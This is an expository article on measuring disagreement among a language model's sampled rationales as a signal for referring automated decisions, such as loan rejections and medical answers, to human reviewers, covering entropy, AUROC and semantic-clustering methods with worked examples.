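# Disagreement among a model's sampled reasons as a warning of unreliable automated decisions

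## What does it mean for a model's reasons to disagree?

Rationale disagreement is how much a language model's reasons differ or conflict across several runs on the same case. Some researchers treat it as a measure of uncertainty. They argue that a decision is more likely to be wrong when the reasons for it vary, and that a person should then review the case before anyone acts on the decision.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and runs it eight times on one file. All eight runs reject the applicant, but they give four different reasons. Three runs cite the applicant's existing debt, two a short employment history, two the length of the loan, and one a low income. The run that cites income also calls the debt acceptable, which contradicts the three that cite debt. If the bank checked only the decisions, it would find perfect agreement and send the rejection.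 Under the proposal, it would compare the reasons, hold the rejection back because they disagree, and pass the file to a loan officer.

A model's verdict is its decision on a case, and its rationale is the text giving its reasons. A case is unanimous if every sampled verdict is the same, as in this example.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, propose this for medical questions. Their system, ProbeGuard, samples eight answers with free-text rationales. When all eight answers match, it checks whether the rationales support one another and whether the answer survives contrary evidence. They expect a model that knows the answer to cite the same medical mechanism each time, and a model repeating an error from its training data to make up a new justification in each run because it has no common mechanism to cite. If the answer does poorly on these checks, the system abstains and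 refers the question to a clinician. Unanimous errors are common enough to matter, since 100 of 746 unanimous first-round votes on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, were wrong.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that in most jurisdictions a declined loan applicant has a right to an explanation, and that supervisors care whether the stated reason is the one that produced the decision. If eight runs of the model give four different reasons, the explanation the applicant receives depends on which run the bank keeps.

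### Why repeated runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. Before each draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

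Suppose a model has written "The main ground for rejection is the applicant's" and gives "debt" a probability of 0.6, "income" 0.3 and "job" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The software draws one word, and the model predicts the next word from the text that now includes it, so a run that draws "income" continues with an argument about income. Two runs on the same file can therefore give different grounds because of one early draw.

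Eight rationales are therefore a small sample from a larger distribution, and a single rationale is a sample of one. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, make the same point about cruxes, the sub-questions on which a model's runs differ and which may change its conclusion. They found that one run was not enough to find all the cruxes, and that the cruxes the model predicted had little relation to those that turned up.

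Commercial services can return different outputs even at temperature 0, which should remove the variation because the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Users also can't always choose the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that the model had rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. Temperature changes how often runs disagree, so a referral threshold tuned at one temperature may not suit another.

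Variation can come from the input as well as from chance. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) uses a loan-approval task to separate variation caused by the wording of a request from variation that remains when the applicant and the wording both stay fixed. It interprets the second kind as a sign that the model has no stable rule leading from applicant to decision. Researchers can also vary the input on purpose. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, paraphrased questions as well as resampling at a given temperature. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave one model five different instructions, each stressing a different concern of content moderators, such as harm or free expression. Disagreement among the resulting responses partly reflects the instructions, so it is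 not quite the same quantity as disagreement among repeated runs of the same prompt.

### What counts as a different reason

Some rationales come before the verdict, so the model produces its decision from text that already includes the reasons. Others come after it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a separate credit model rejected a loan application, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote to the applicant that the length of the loan was the strongest factor in the rejection.

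Neither kind reliably records what caused the verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model can produce convincing, reason-like text that does not reveal the factors behind its prediction. Disagreement among rationales is therefore a difference between texts, which may not reflect a difference in what caused the verdicts. It may still predict errors, but showing this requires evidence beyond the rationales themselves.

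"Debt payments take 48% of income" and "nearly half of the applicant's earnings go on existing loans" are the same reason in different words, so they do not count as disagreement. "The debt is too high" and "the employment history is too short" are different reasons, but both can be true of the same person. "The debt is too high" and "the debt is acceptable" conflict, so at least one must be wrong. A measure that does not separate different reasons from conflicting ones will treat a file with several real weaknesses much like a file that the model has misread.

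### Three signals of doubt

Researchers usually compare rationale disagreement with two older signals that a system could use instead.

Verdict disagreement is the degree to which the sampled verdicts on one case differ. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measure agreement instead, as the share of sampled answers that match the model's main answer. In the loan case that share is eight out of eight, so verdict disagreement is zero. If two runs had approved the loan, the share would be 0.75. Measuring verdict disagreement requires only the model's verdicts, but it takes several runs. Ni and colleagues drew twenty samples per question, and they say they trained a model to report its confidence in one go to avoid the computation that so much sampling requires.

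Measuring rationale disagreement takes the same repeated runs, with longer output because the model must write out its reasons each time. The rationales must then be compared, and N rationales form N(N−1)/2 pairs, or 28 for eight samples and 190 for twenty. ProbeGuard scores each pair in both directions with an entailment model, which classifies whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. With eight samples, this takes 56 classifications per unanimous question. ProbeGuard's search for contrary evidence adds a call to write search queries, a round of retrieval and eight new answers.

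Measuring disagreement takes less extra computation if a system already collects reasons. Wawer and Chudziak's method used five runs, five embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and ten comparisons for each post it moderated. Two rival methods that resampled a single agent used ten runs each. Once the five runs had produced reasons, Wawer and Chudziak's method added only the embeddings and comparisons.

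Stated confidence is the probability or score a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. It takes one run. Tanneru and colleagues asked models to attach a percentage to each reasoning step and to the final answer. In their sample exchange, about how many peaches a boy has, the model gave 100% for every step and for the answer. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, find this signal appealing because it takes little computation and is the one users normally see. They also show how repeated sampling can be done during training instead of during use. They sampled each training question many times, turned the agreement among answers into a target confidence, and trained the model to state that number in a single run.

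Ni and colleagues list a fourth candidate signal, the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. Many commercial services do not provide access to these probabilities, whereas the other three signals require only text.

### Referral and how to score it

Referral means withholding the automated verdict and passing the case to a human reviewer. A referral rule can be measured by its coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides without referral, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases. If the bank's system receives 1,000 applications and refers 200, coverage is 80%. If 40 of its verdicts on the other 800 are wrong, selective risk is 5%.

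Whether a selective risk of 5% is good depends on the model's error rate without referrals. Suppose it would have got 100 of the 1,000 applications wrong. The 200 referred files then contain 60 of those errors. If the bank had picked 200 files at random, they would have contained about 20 errors, and selective risk would have stayed at about 10%. A signal is useful only if it concentrates errors among the referred cases. Stricter rules usually lower both coverage and selective risk, but Wang and colleagues note that accepting more questions can also lower the error rate if the model gets most of the additional ones right.

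Both figures depend on where the bank sets its cutoff, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong verdict as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong verdicts have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong verdict has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct verdict, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ones get 1, as Becker and Soatto (2024) explain in *Cycles of Thought*.

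In AUROC, a tied pair counts as half. Verdict disagreement is zero on every unanimous case, so all pairs are tied and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, however many of the verdicts are wrong. Rationale disagreement is meant to help distinguish wrong verdicts from correct ones in these cases.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model whose stated confidence is 95% on every correct verdict and 90% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even if half its verdicts are wrong and that confidence is far too high.

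Coverage can be counted directly, but calculating selective risk or AUROC requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. Exam questions come with an answer key, but a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. For content moderation, Wawer and Chudziak instead tested whether each signal picked out the posts on which human annotators had disagreed, which is not the same as finding errors.

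### Where the idea came from

Reading agreement as a sign of correctness goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. To improve accuracy, they had models reason step by step, sampled 40 reasoning paths per question and took the most common final answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, and five or ten paths were enough for most of such gains. They also found that the share of paths that gave the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it as an "uncertainty estimate". Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, later found that a model's reasoning mode makes its wrong answers coincide more often, which makes that estimate less reliable. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*,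 looked for disagreement instead. They had GPT-3 write 238 short biographical passages, drew twenty further versions of each at a temperature of 1, and checked every sentence against them. A model trained on a great deal of text about Lionel Messi will call him a footballer in every version, while the details it invents about an obscure person change from one version to the next.

Later work compared reasons instead of answers. Tanneru and colleagues measured how far a model's explanations for the same question agreed, and Becker and Soatto computed confidence in an answer from a set of sampled explanations, giving more weight to those that fit the question logically. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, illustrate why researchers compare reasons, using a question for which three of four sampled answers mention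 New York City but the reasoning behind them diverges and is often inaccurate. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of driving models, listed variance among explanations as a possible new way to measure uncertainty. ProbeGuard then adapted semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, to the rationales behind unanimous votes.

Self-consistency was based on nearly the opposite view of differing reasons. Wang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a hard problem usually has several routes to its correct answer, so an answer reached by different routes deserves more trust. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. One path subtracts both distances from 60. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. Both paths are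 valid and give 25 miles.

*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes an arithmetic problem for which every sampled answer from Claude 4.5 Sonnet was −99,999, but the correct answer was 100,001. In one reasoning path, the model miscounted a string of minus signs. In another, it compared the problem with simpler ones and misread the product inside the brackets. The sampled answers to the cyclist problem also agreed despite different reasoning, but they were correct.

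Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, take the more trusting view for content moderation. When different reasons lead to the same verdict, their default rule is to accept the verdict automatically and keep a record of the different explanations. That rule could also suit the loan applicant. Someone with heavy debts and no steady job may deserve rejection on either ground alone. The rejection would then be overdetermined, and rationales that cite different grounds would each describe the application correctly.

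## Why would scattered reasons point to a wrong decision?

If a model has learned why a verdict is right, the correct reason has a high probability each time the model writes a rationale, so most runs should cite it. If the model is guessing or repeating an error, no reason stands out. Each run must still give one, so the model makes one up, and random sampling produces different reasons in different runs. Scattered reasons therefore suggest that the model had no basis for its verdict, which makes the verdict more likely to be wrong.

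Wang and colleagues rely on this argument in ProbeGuard, much as Manakul and colleagues did when checking facts.

The last step depends on how often a guess is wrong. A model that guesses at random will get about 80 of 100 five-option exam questions wrong, but only about 50 of 100 loan applications where it chooses between approval and rejection. Improvised reasons are therefore weaker evidence of error in a yes-or-no decision than in a five-option question. A model may also have memorized a correct answer without the explanation, in which case it would improvise a reason in every run and still be right.

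### What reasons can add to a count of verdicts

Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all outcomes, measured in bits. It is 0 if every run gives the same outcome, 1 if the runs split evenly between two outcomes, and 2 if they split evenly among four.

Let Q be the case, A the verdict and R the ground that the rationale cites. Then

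H(R, A | Q) = H(A | Q) + H(R | A, Q)

The total disagreement among runs equals the disagreement among their verdicts plus the average disagreement among the reasons given by runs that reached the same verdict. Comparing verdicts measures only the first term, so the reasons can add information only through the second.

In the loan example, all eight runs reject the applicant, so the first term is 0. The four grounds appear three, two, two and one times, which makes the second term 1.91 bits. Whenever the runs all reach the same decision, only the second term remains.

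Suppose six runs reject and two approve. Three rejections cite debt, three cite employment history, and both approvals cite income. The first term is 0.81 bits. The grounds for rejection split evenly, which gives 1 bit, and the grounds for approval agree, which gives 0. Weighting these values by the number of runs gives 0.75 bits for the second term and a total of 1.56 bits.

If the bank ignored the verdicts and measured the spread of all eight grounds together, it would also get 1.56 bits. More than half of that figure repeats the split among verdicts, because runs that reach opposite verdicts give different reasons. Wang and colleagues, whose detector RACE scores answers and reasoning together, write the total as H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q). The last term is the information that reasons and answers share, which is subtracted so that it isn't counted twice.

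R has to stand for the ground a rationale gives, not its exact words. Eight rationales are rarely identical word for word, so if R were the full text, the second term would be about 3 bits in nearly every unanimous case, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

### Variation that has nothing to do with error

The identity holds for any two things recorded about a run, even if R is only the first word of the rationale. A large second term therefore shows only that R varies among runs with the same verdict. Whether that variation is related to error is an empirical question.

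*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates three sources of variation in a model's responses: an ambiguous input, a gap in the model's knowledge, and the randomness of sampling. The argument from improvisation concerns only the knowledge gap. The sources also interact, because an ambiguous request can spread probability over several readings, which makes sampling more variable. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Don't You Know?* that many uncertainty measures work well when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty, but get worse or become misleading when other sources are present.

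People who agree on a verdict also give different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) examined 1,002 pairs of sentences, each with an agreed label for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair came with three explanations people had written for its label. For 613 pairs (61%), the explanations fell into more than one category of reasoning. For a pair involving a sweatshirt and a tank top, one person explained the label by noting that people don't usually wear the two together, and another by saying that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska.

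Reasoning was mixed for 78% of pairs in which the first sentence implied the second, but for only 48% of pairs in which the first neither implied nor contradicted the second. If a model's rationales also vary more for one type of verdict than another, a single referral threshold would send more verdicts of that type to reviewers even if both types were equally accurate.

Some of the variation in people's reasons comes from personal habit. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Repeated runs of one model lack this source of variation, so the human figures are a poor guide to how much a model's reasons should vary.

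### The condition for a useful signal

Rationale disagreement helps only if it is more common among wrong verdicts than among right ones with the same level of verdict agreement. If a is the share of runs that agree on the verdict, the condition is

P(scattered | wrong, a) > P(scattered | right, a)

Suppose a bank has 1,000 unanimous cases, 100 of them wrong, and the rationales scatter in 60% of the wrong cases and 30% of the right ones. If the bank referred every case with scattered rationales, it would refer 60 wrong verdicts and 270 right ones. The error rate would be 18% among the referred cases and 6% among the rest, compared with 10% overall. Scatter would therefore help the bank find errors, although about four out of five referrals would be unnecessary. If the rationales scattered in 30% of both groups, choosing cases at random would work just as well.

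The comparison has to hold verdict agreement fixed, because rationale disagreement can otherwise seem to predict errors only because it tends to occur when verdicts disagree. Suppose that verdicts are unanimous in 800 cases and split in 200. In the unanimous cases, 10% of verdicts are wrong and 20% of cases have scattered rationales. In the split cases, the figures are 40% and 80%. Suppose also that scatter and error are unrelated within each group. Across all 1,000 cases, rationales still scatter in 50% of the wrong cases and 29% of the right ones, although scatter predicts errors no better than chance within either group.

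### Decisions with several sound grounds

The main objection is that many correct decisions have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose an applicant has too much debt, too short an employment history and too low an income, and the bank's policy is to reject anyone who fails on any one of these. If the model gives one reason per run and gives each equally often, the second term is 1.58 bits. A wrong rejection with three equally frequent improvised reasons would produce the same value.

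Such cases are common in lending. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer lending, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. It doesn't set a number of reasons, but it considers disclosing more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The clearest rejections could look the most doubtful, because each additional test an applicant fails makes the rejection more secure and adds another reason that a run could give. Approvals would be less affected, because under this policy an applicant must pass every test to be approved. A bank that referred cases with scattered reasons might therefore hold back many sound rejections while letting mistaken approvals through.

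Wawer and Chudziak found a pattern of this kind in content moderation. Among posts on which at least four of their five runs agreed, human annotators disagreed less when the runs gave dissimilar reasons (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when the reasons were similar (0.59), though the group with similar reasons had only 41 posts. Sorting cases by both reasons and verdicts predicted human disagreement better than measuring the spread of reasons alone when the runs used different instructions, but not when all five used the same ones.

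### Contradictory, complementary and reworded reasons

The strength of the objection depends on whether the reasons conflict (contradictory), differ but can be true together (complementary), or differ only in wording (reworded).

Contradiction is the strongest evidence of a mistake because two contradictory statements can't both be true, so at least one must be false even if no outside source is available. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), annotators judged both sentences false in 63.1% of the contradictions that ChatGPT produced. However, a decision can be right even when a reason given for it is false. Suppose a model rejects an applicant in all four runs, but its reasons describe the applicant's debt as acceptable in one run and excessive in the other three. Someone has to check the debt. If it is excessive, the rejection stands and only the one rationale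 was wrong.

The argument from improvisation therefore applies best to contradictory reasons. It applies to complementary reasons only when a case has a single correct ground, as may be true of an exam question about the mechanism of a disease. If a loan application is soundly rejected on several grounds, one would expect complementary reasons. The argument does not apply to reworded reasons.

It might also help if the bank asked the model to list, in each run, every ground that suffices for rejection. The lists for an overdetermined case should then largely match, while lists of improvised reasons should still vary. This would work only if the model reliably listed every such ground, since omitting one in some runs would look like disagreement.

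### Errors that bring their own justification

Overdetermined decisions, which several reasons independently support, cause false alarms. Another objection is that the signal would miss errors for which the model gives the same justification each time. A model trained on text that repeats the misconception that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun could reproduce both the wrong answer and its explanation. Similarly, a model that had learned an outdated debt limit would cite that limit in every run, so its rationales would agree.

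Even if a shared error has no true mechanism behind it, as ProbeGuard's design assumes, the runs may all cite the same false mechanism, which can be just as common in the training data as a true one. The assumption that runs have no shared reason to cite is more plausible for isolated errors, such as a wrong date or a drug name confused with a similar one, because people seldom write explanations for those.

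Research on answers gives some reason to take the objection seriously. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that errors repeated in every sample did not become rarer in larger models, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) linked greater consistency to greater vulnerability to medical mistakes. Neither finding shows how often the reasons behind repeated errors also match. If 100 unanimous verdicts are wrong and the samples give the same justification for 40 of them, even a perfect measure of rationale disagreement could flag at most 60.

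### Can the pattern of disagreement reveal its cause?

Ambiguity, missing knowledge and chance can all make runs differ. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (EMNLP 2025), Nan, He and colleagues tried to identify the cause in a given case from the responses themselves. They sampled ten answers per question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model then read all ten answers and attributed the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both.

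One question asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some responses named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden, who served until July. The answers differed because the question gave no date, which was clear from the explanations but would not have been from the names alone. Another question asked for the sequence of energy changes in a flashlight. Half the answers started from electrical energy and half from chemical energy. The second model traced the split to a mistaken claim in some responses that a battery stores electrical energy.

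To test these diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified each question, sampled ten new answers and measured how far the entropy fell. Clarification should have removed more of the disagreement where ambiguity was the cause.

| Questions and model | Ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
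| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

In all four tests, clarification reduced disagreement most for the questions labeled ambiguous. But in the last test the gap was only four percentage points, and clarification also removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement attributed to missing knowledge. The diagnoses are informative, but they do not fully separate the causes of disagreement.

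For questions that seemed to need missing knowledge, the second model named the missing concept, and a web search supplied a short passage about it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, and Llama 3 8B's from 28% to 35%. The main comparison was with the same questions without a passage, so some of the gain might have come from any relevant reading. Nan and colleagues also inspected 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand. The model still got 23 of them wrong after reading the passage, mostly through lapses in logic or errors in long calculations. In different runs of one acid-base problem, it confused moles with concentration, misidentified the limiting reagent or made arithmetic errors. Reasons can therefore scatter because a model applies knowledge unreliably, even when it has the relevant facts.

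The study did not directly measure whether the diagnoses were correct, and *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models judge the source of uncertainty poorly. They tend to attribute it to an ambiguous question and seldom to their own inability to answer. Nan and colleagues also selected only questions on which the answers already disagreed. Their results support reading the explanations when verdicts conflict, but they did not test whether different reasons reveal anything when every verdict is the same.

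## How is disagreement among reasons measured?

To refer cases automatically, a bank must reduce each set of rationales to a number it can compare with a cutoff. It samples several rationales, identifies the deciding reason in each, compares those reasons in pairs, and combines the comparisons into one score. A mistake at any step can make the reasons look more or less consistent than they are.

Suppose a model rejects an application in all eight runs. The reason given is the applicant's debt in four runs, a short employment history in two and a missing document in two. The entropy of the verdicts is 0, so any warning has to come from the reasons.

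Most of the available methods were developed for short answers to factual questions. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. ProbeGuard applies semantic entropy to reasons by grouping them instead of the answers.

### How many samples, and at what temperature?

Runs sampled at too low a temperature are nearly identical and reveal little, while runs at too high a temperature stop making sense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5 on two sets of questions. At 1.5, many answers were meaningless combinations of words, and the test for whether answers had the same meaning was right only 61% of the time, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language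 models using semantic entropy*, sampled newer models at a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Neither study sampled reasons for decisions, so a bank would have to try several temperatures on its own cases.

Both studies used ten samples per question. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty and saw no significant improvement beyond ten. Measuring disagreement among reasons may require more samples, because a loan file offers more possible reasons for a decision than a trivia question has plausible answers, and a small sample misses some of them.

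Missing grounds make the measured entropy too low. Suppose a model has four grounds for rejection and gives each a quarter of the time. The true entropy is 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The measured value averages 1.17 nats with eight samples and about 1.31 with twenty. If the bank tuned a cutoff on twenty samples and later drew only eight to save money, it would therefore refer too few cases.

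Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate entropy from fewer samples. They treat the true distribution of meanings as unknown and average the entropy over all possible distributions, weighting each by its probability given the counts so far. They stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average, they needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues to detect errors equally well.

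Part of that gain comes from using the probability that the model assigns to each sampled answer, because an answer's meaning must be at least as probable as its exact wording. The exact wording of a long rationale is so improbable that this minimum would be close to zero, so the gain may be smaller for rationales than for short answers.

### Which part of the rationale to compare

A rationale usually contains more than the deciding reason. One run may discuss income, debt and employment before rejecting an applicant for debt, while another mentions only debt. A comparison of the full texts could count these as different reasons.

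Farquhar and colleagues met the same problem in biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. A resampled sentence might describe the person's family in one version and profession in another, so the text could vary even when the model was certain of the facts. So they had a model break the biographies into 150 individual claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they measured how much those answers and the original claim differed in meaning. The questions were the main source of error because they sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim.

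A bank could use this approach by asking the model in separate runs whether the applicant's debt is acceptable. The answers would show whether the model is consistent about the debt, even if it originally rejected the applicant for other reasons in some runs.

Having the model state its main ground in a separate field would take less work but can discard evidence of disagreement. For example, one run may mainly cite low income but also call the debt acceptable, which contradicts the runs that cite excessive debt. If the bank keeps only the main grounds, it will miss that contradiction.

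In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose to keep every claim. They split a mathematical solution into short claims, write numbers, units and variable names in a standard form, and line up the claims of two solutions in order. Each unmatched claim adds to the distance between the solutions. Two solutions that make the same claims in a different order therefore count as partly different. That may suit a calculation better than a loan decision, where it makes no difference whether the model discusses debt or employment first. They have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results.

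### How to tell whether two reasons are the same

Kuhn and colleagues treat two texts as equivalent if each follows from the other. They attach the question to both answers, so that "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris", and run an entailment model in both directions. A new answer joins an existing group if it matches that group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. They checked by hand 300 samples from each of two question sets, and the test was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other.

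Small error rates add up over several comparisons. Suppose eight reasons all mean the same thing, and grouping them takes seven comparisons, each with an independent 93% chance of being right. The chance that all eight end up in one group is then only 60%. In the other 40% of cases, consistent reasons would appear to disagree.

Requiring entailment in both directions also separates reasons that differ only in detail. "Debt payments take 48% of income, which is too much" implies "the debt is too high", but the reverse doesn't hold. Farquhar and colleagues saw this when they asked a model for the launch date of a television service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998, so the method treated the model as uncertain. For the biographies, they used a looser rule that matches two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.

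The grouping can also depend on the order of the samples, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose "too little money is left after debt payments" matches both "the debt is too high" and "the income is too low", but these two don't match each other. If the reason about money left over comes first, all three form one group. If the reason about debt comes first, the one about income goes in a separate group. Kuhn and colleagues rarely saw unclear cases among short answers, but reasons for decisions overlap more.

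A faster way to compare two reasons is to compute the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, grouped short answers this way and predicted errors about as well as with an entailment model. Each group has a representative answer that a person can inspect. However, they chose how much answers in a group could differ by testing which limit best predicted errors for each model and set of questions. A bank would need cases with known outcomes to do the same.

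Embeddings typically fail by missing negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models failed to place a headline about polar bear research much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same problem with "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and tries to reduce it by further training embedding models on examples of negation and hedging.

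"The debt is acceptable" and "the debt is not acceptable" could therefore end up in the same group. Wawer and Chudziak compared their moderators' reasons by embeddings, so they may have missed some such conflicts.

Software can also compare the numbers or quotations cited in different reasons. This takes little computation and is easy to check, but two reasons can cite the same debt figure and disagree about whether it is too high. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used a similar check to look for faulty translations of mathematics problems. The check caught a Chinese version that left out the number of vacant apartments, but missed Bengali and Chinese versions that shortened "13 puppies with spots" to "13 puppies", because the number was still there.

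The remaining option is to have a second language model compare the reasons. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the entailment model for sentence-length answers, partly because it agreed well with human raters. A prompt can also tell the model which reasons count as the same for the task, for example "high debt" and "large monthly repayments". The result then depends on how the prompt is worded.

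### Three scores

The simplest scores use groups, or clusters, of equivalent reasons. One of them, semantic entropy, is −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share of the reasons. Kuhn and colleagues calculate each share from the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these are treated as three separate answers, and 0.33 if the two versions of Paris are merged. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the number of answers in each cluster, and it worked about as well.

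In the loan example, the shares are 4/8, 2/8 and 2/8, so reason entropy is 1.04 nats. The maximum for eight reasons is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which occurs when all eight differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples can be compared, which gives 0.5 here. However, the resulting score still depends partly on the number of samples. For the model with four equally likely grounds, the average score would fall from 0.56 with eight samples to 0.44 with twenty, although the model's behavior is the same.

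Another score is the share of sampled reasons that fall in the largest cluster, which is 50% in the loan example. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) used the same kind of share as a baseline measure of confidence in answers. With six samples per question, two or more clusters tied for largest on 28.9% of questions for one model and 14.2% for another. A tie among reasons would not change the score, but the bank would have no single most common reason to give the applicant.

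Mean mutual entailment compares reasons in pairs, without grouping them into clusters. For each pair, an entailment model estimates the probability that each reason implies the other, and software averages the two probabilities. The score is the mean of these averages over all pairs. In the loan example, if every probability is either 0 or 1, the four debt reasons form six matching pairs and the other two groups form one each, so the score is 8 out of 28, or 0.29. Shukla and colleagues base their measure of stability on the same quantity but use only runs that reached the most common answer, so a split among verdicts does not affect it.

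Entropy rises with disagreement, while the other two scores rise with agreement. To measure disagreement with those two, a bank would subtract each from 1, which gives 0.50 and 0.71.

The scores can rank the same cases differently:

| Sizes of the clusters | Entropy (nats) | Largest cluster | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 28 of 28 |
| 4, 4 | 0.69 | 50% | 12 of 28 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 1.04 | 50% | 8 of 28 |
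| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 50% | 6 of 28 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.39 | 25% | 4 of 28 |

In three of these cases, the largest cluster contains 50% of the reasons, regardless of how the rest are distributed. The last two cases have the same entropy, although only one has a clear leading reason.

Mistakes about whether two reasons mean the same thing can matter more than the choice of score. Raveendran and colleagues point out that merging different meanings makes uncertainty look too low, and splitting paraphrases makes it look too high. If the judge splits the four debt reasons in the loan example into "high debt" and "large repayments", entropy rises from 1.04 to 1.39. If it merges the short employment history with the missing document, entropy falls to 0.69.

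None of the three scores distinguishes conflicting reasons from different ones that are compatible. Suppose the two runs that cite employment also call the debt acceptable. They then contradict each of the four runs that cite debt, which makes eight contradictory pairs. All three scores stay the same if the bank compares only the main grounds. A bank that wants to detect contradictions has to count them separately, much as RACE scores them step by step.

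Semantic entropy has done well at detecting wrong answers. On trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 different meanings among ten samples when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. These results may not carry over to reasons, because two different reasons for a rejection can both be right, which is seldom true of two different answers to a trivia question.

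### Comparing explanations as graphs

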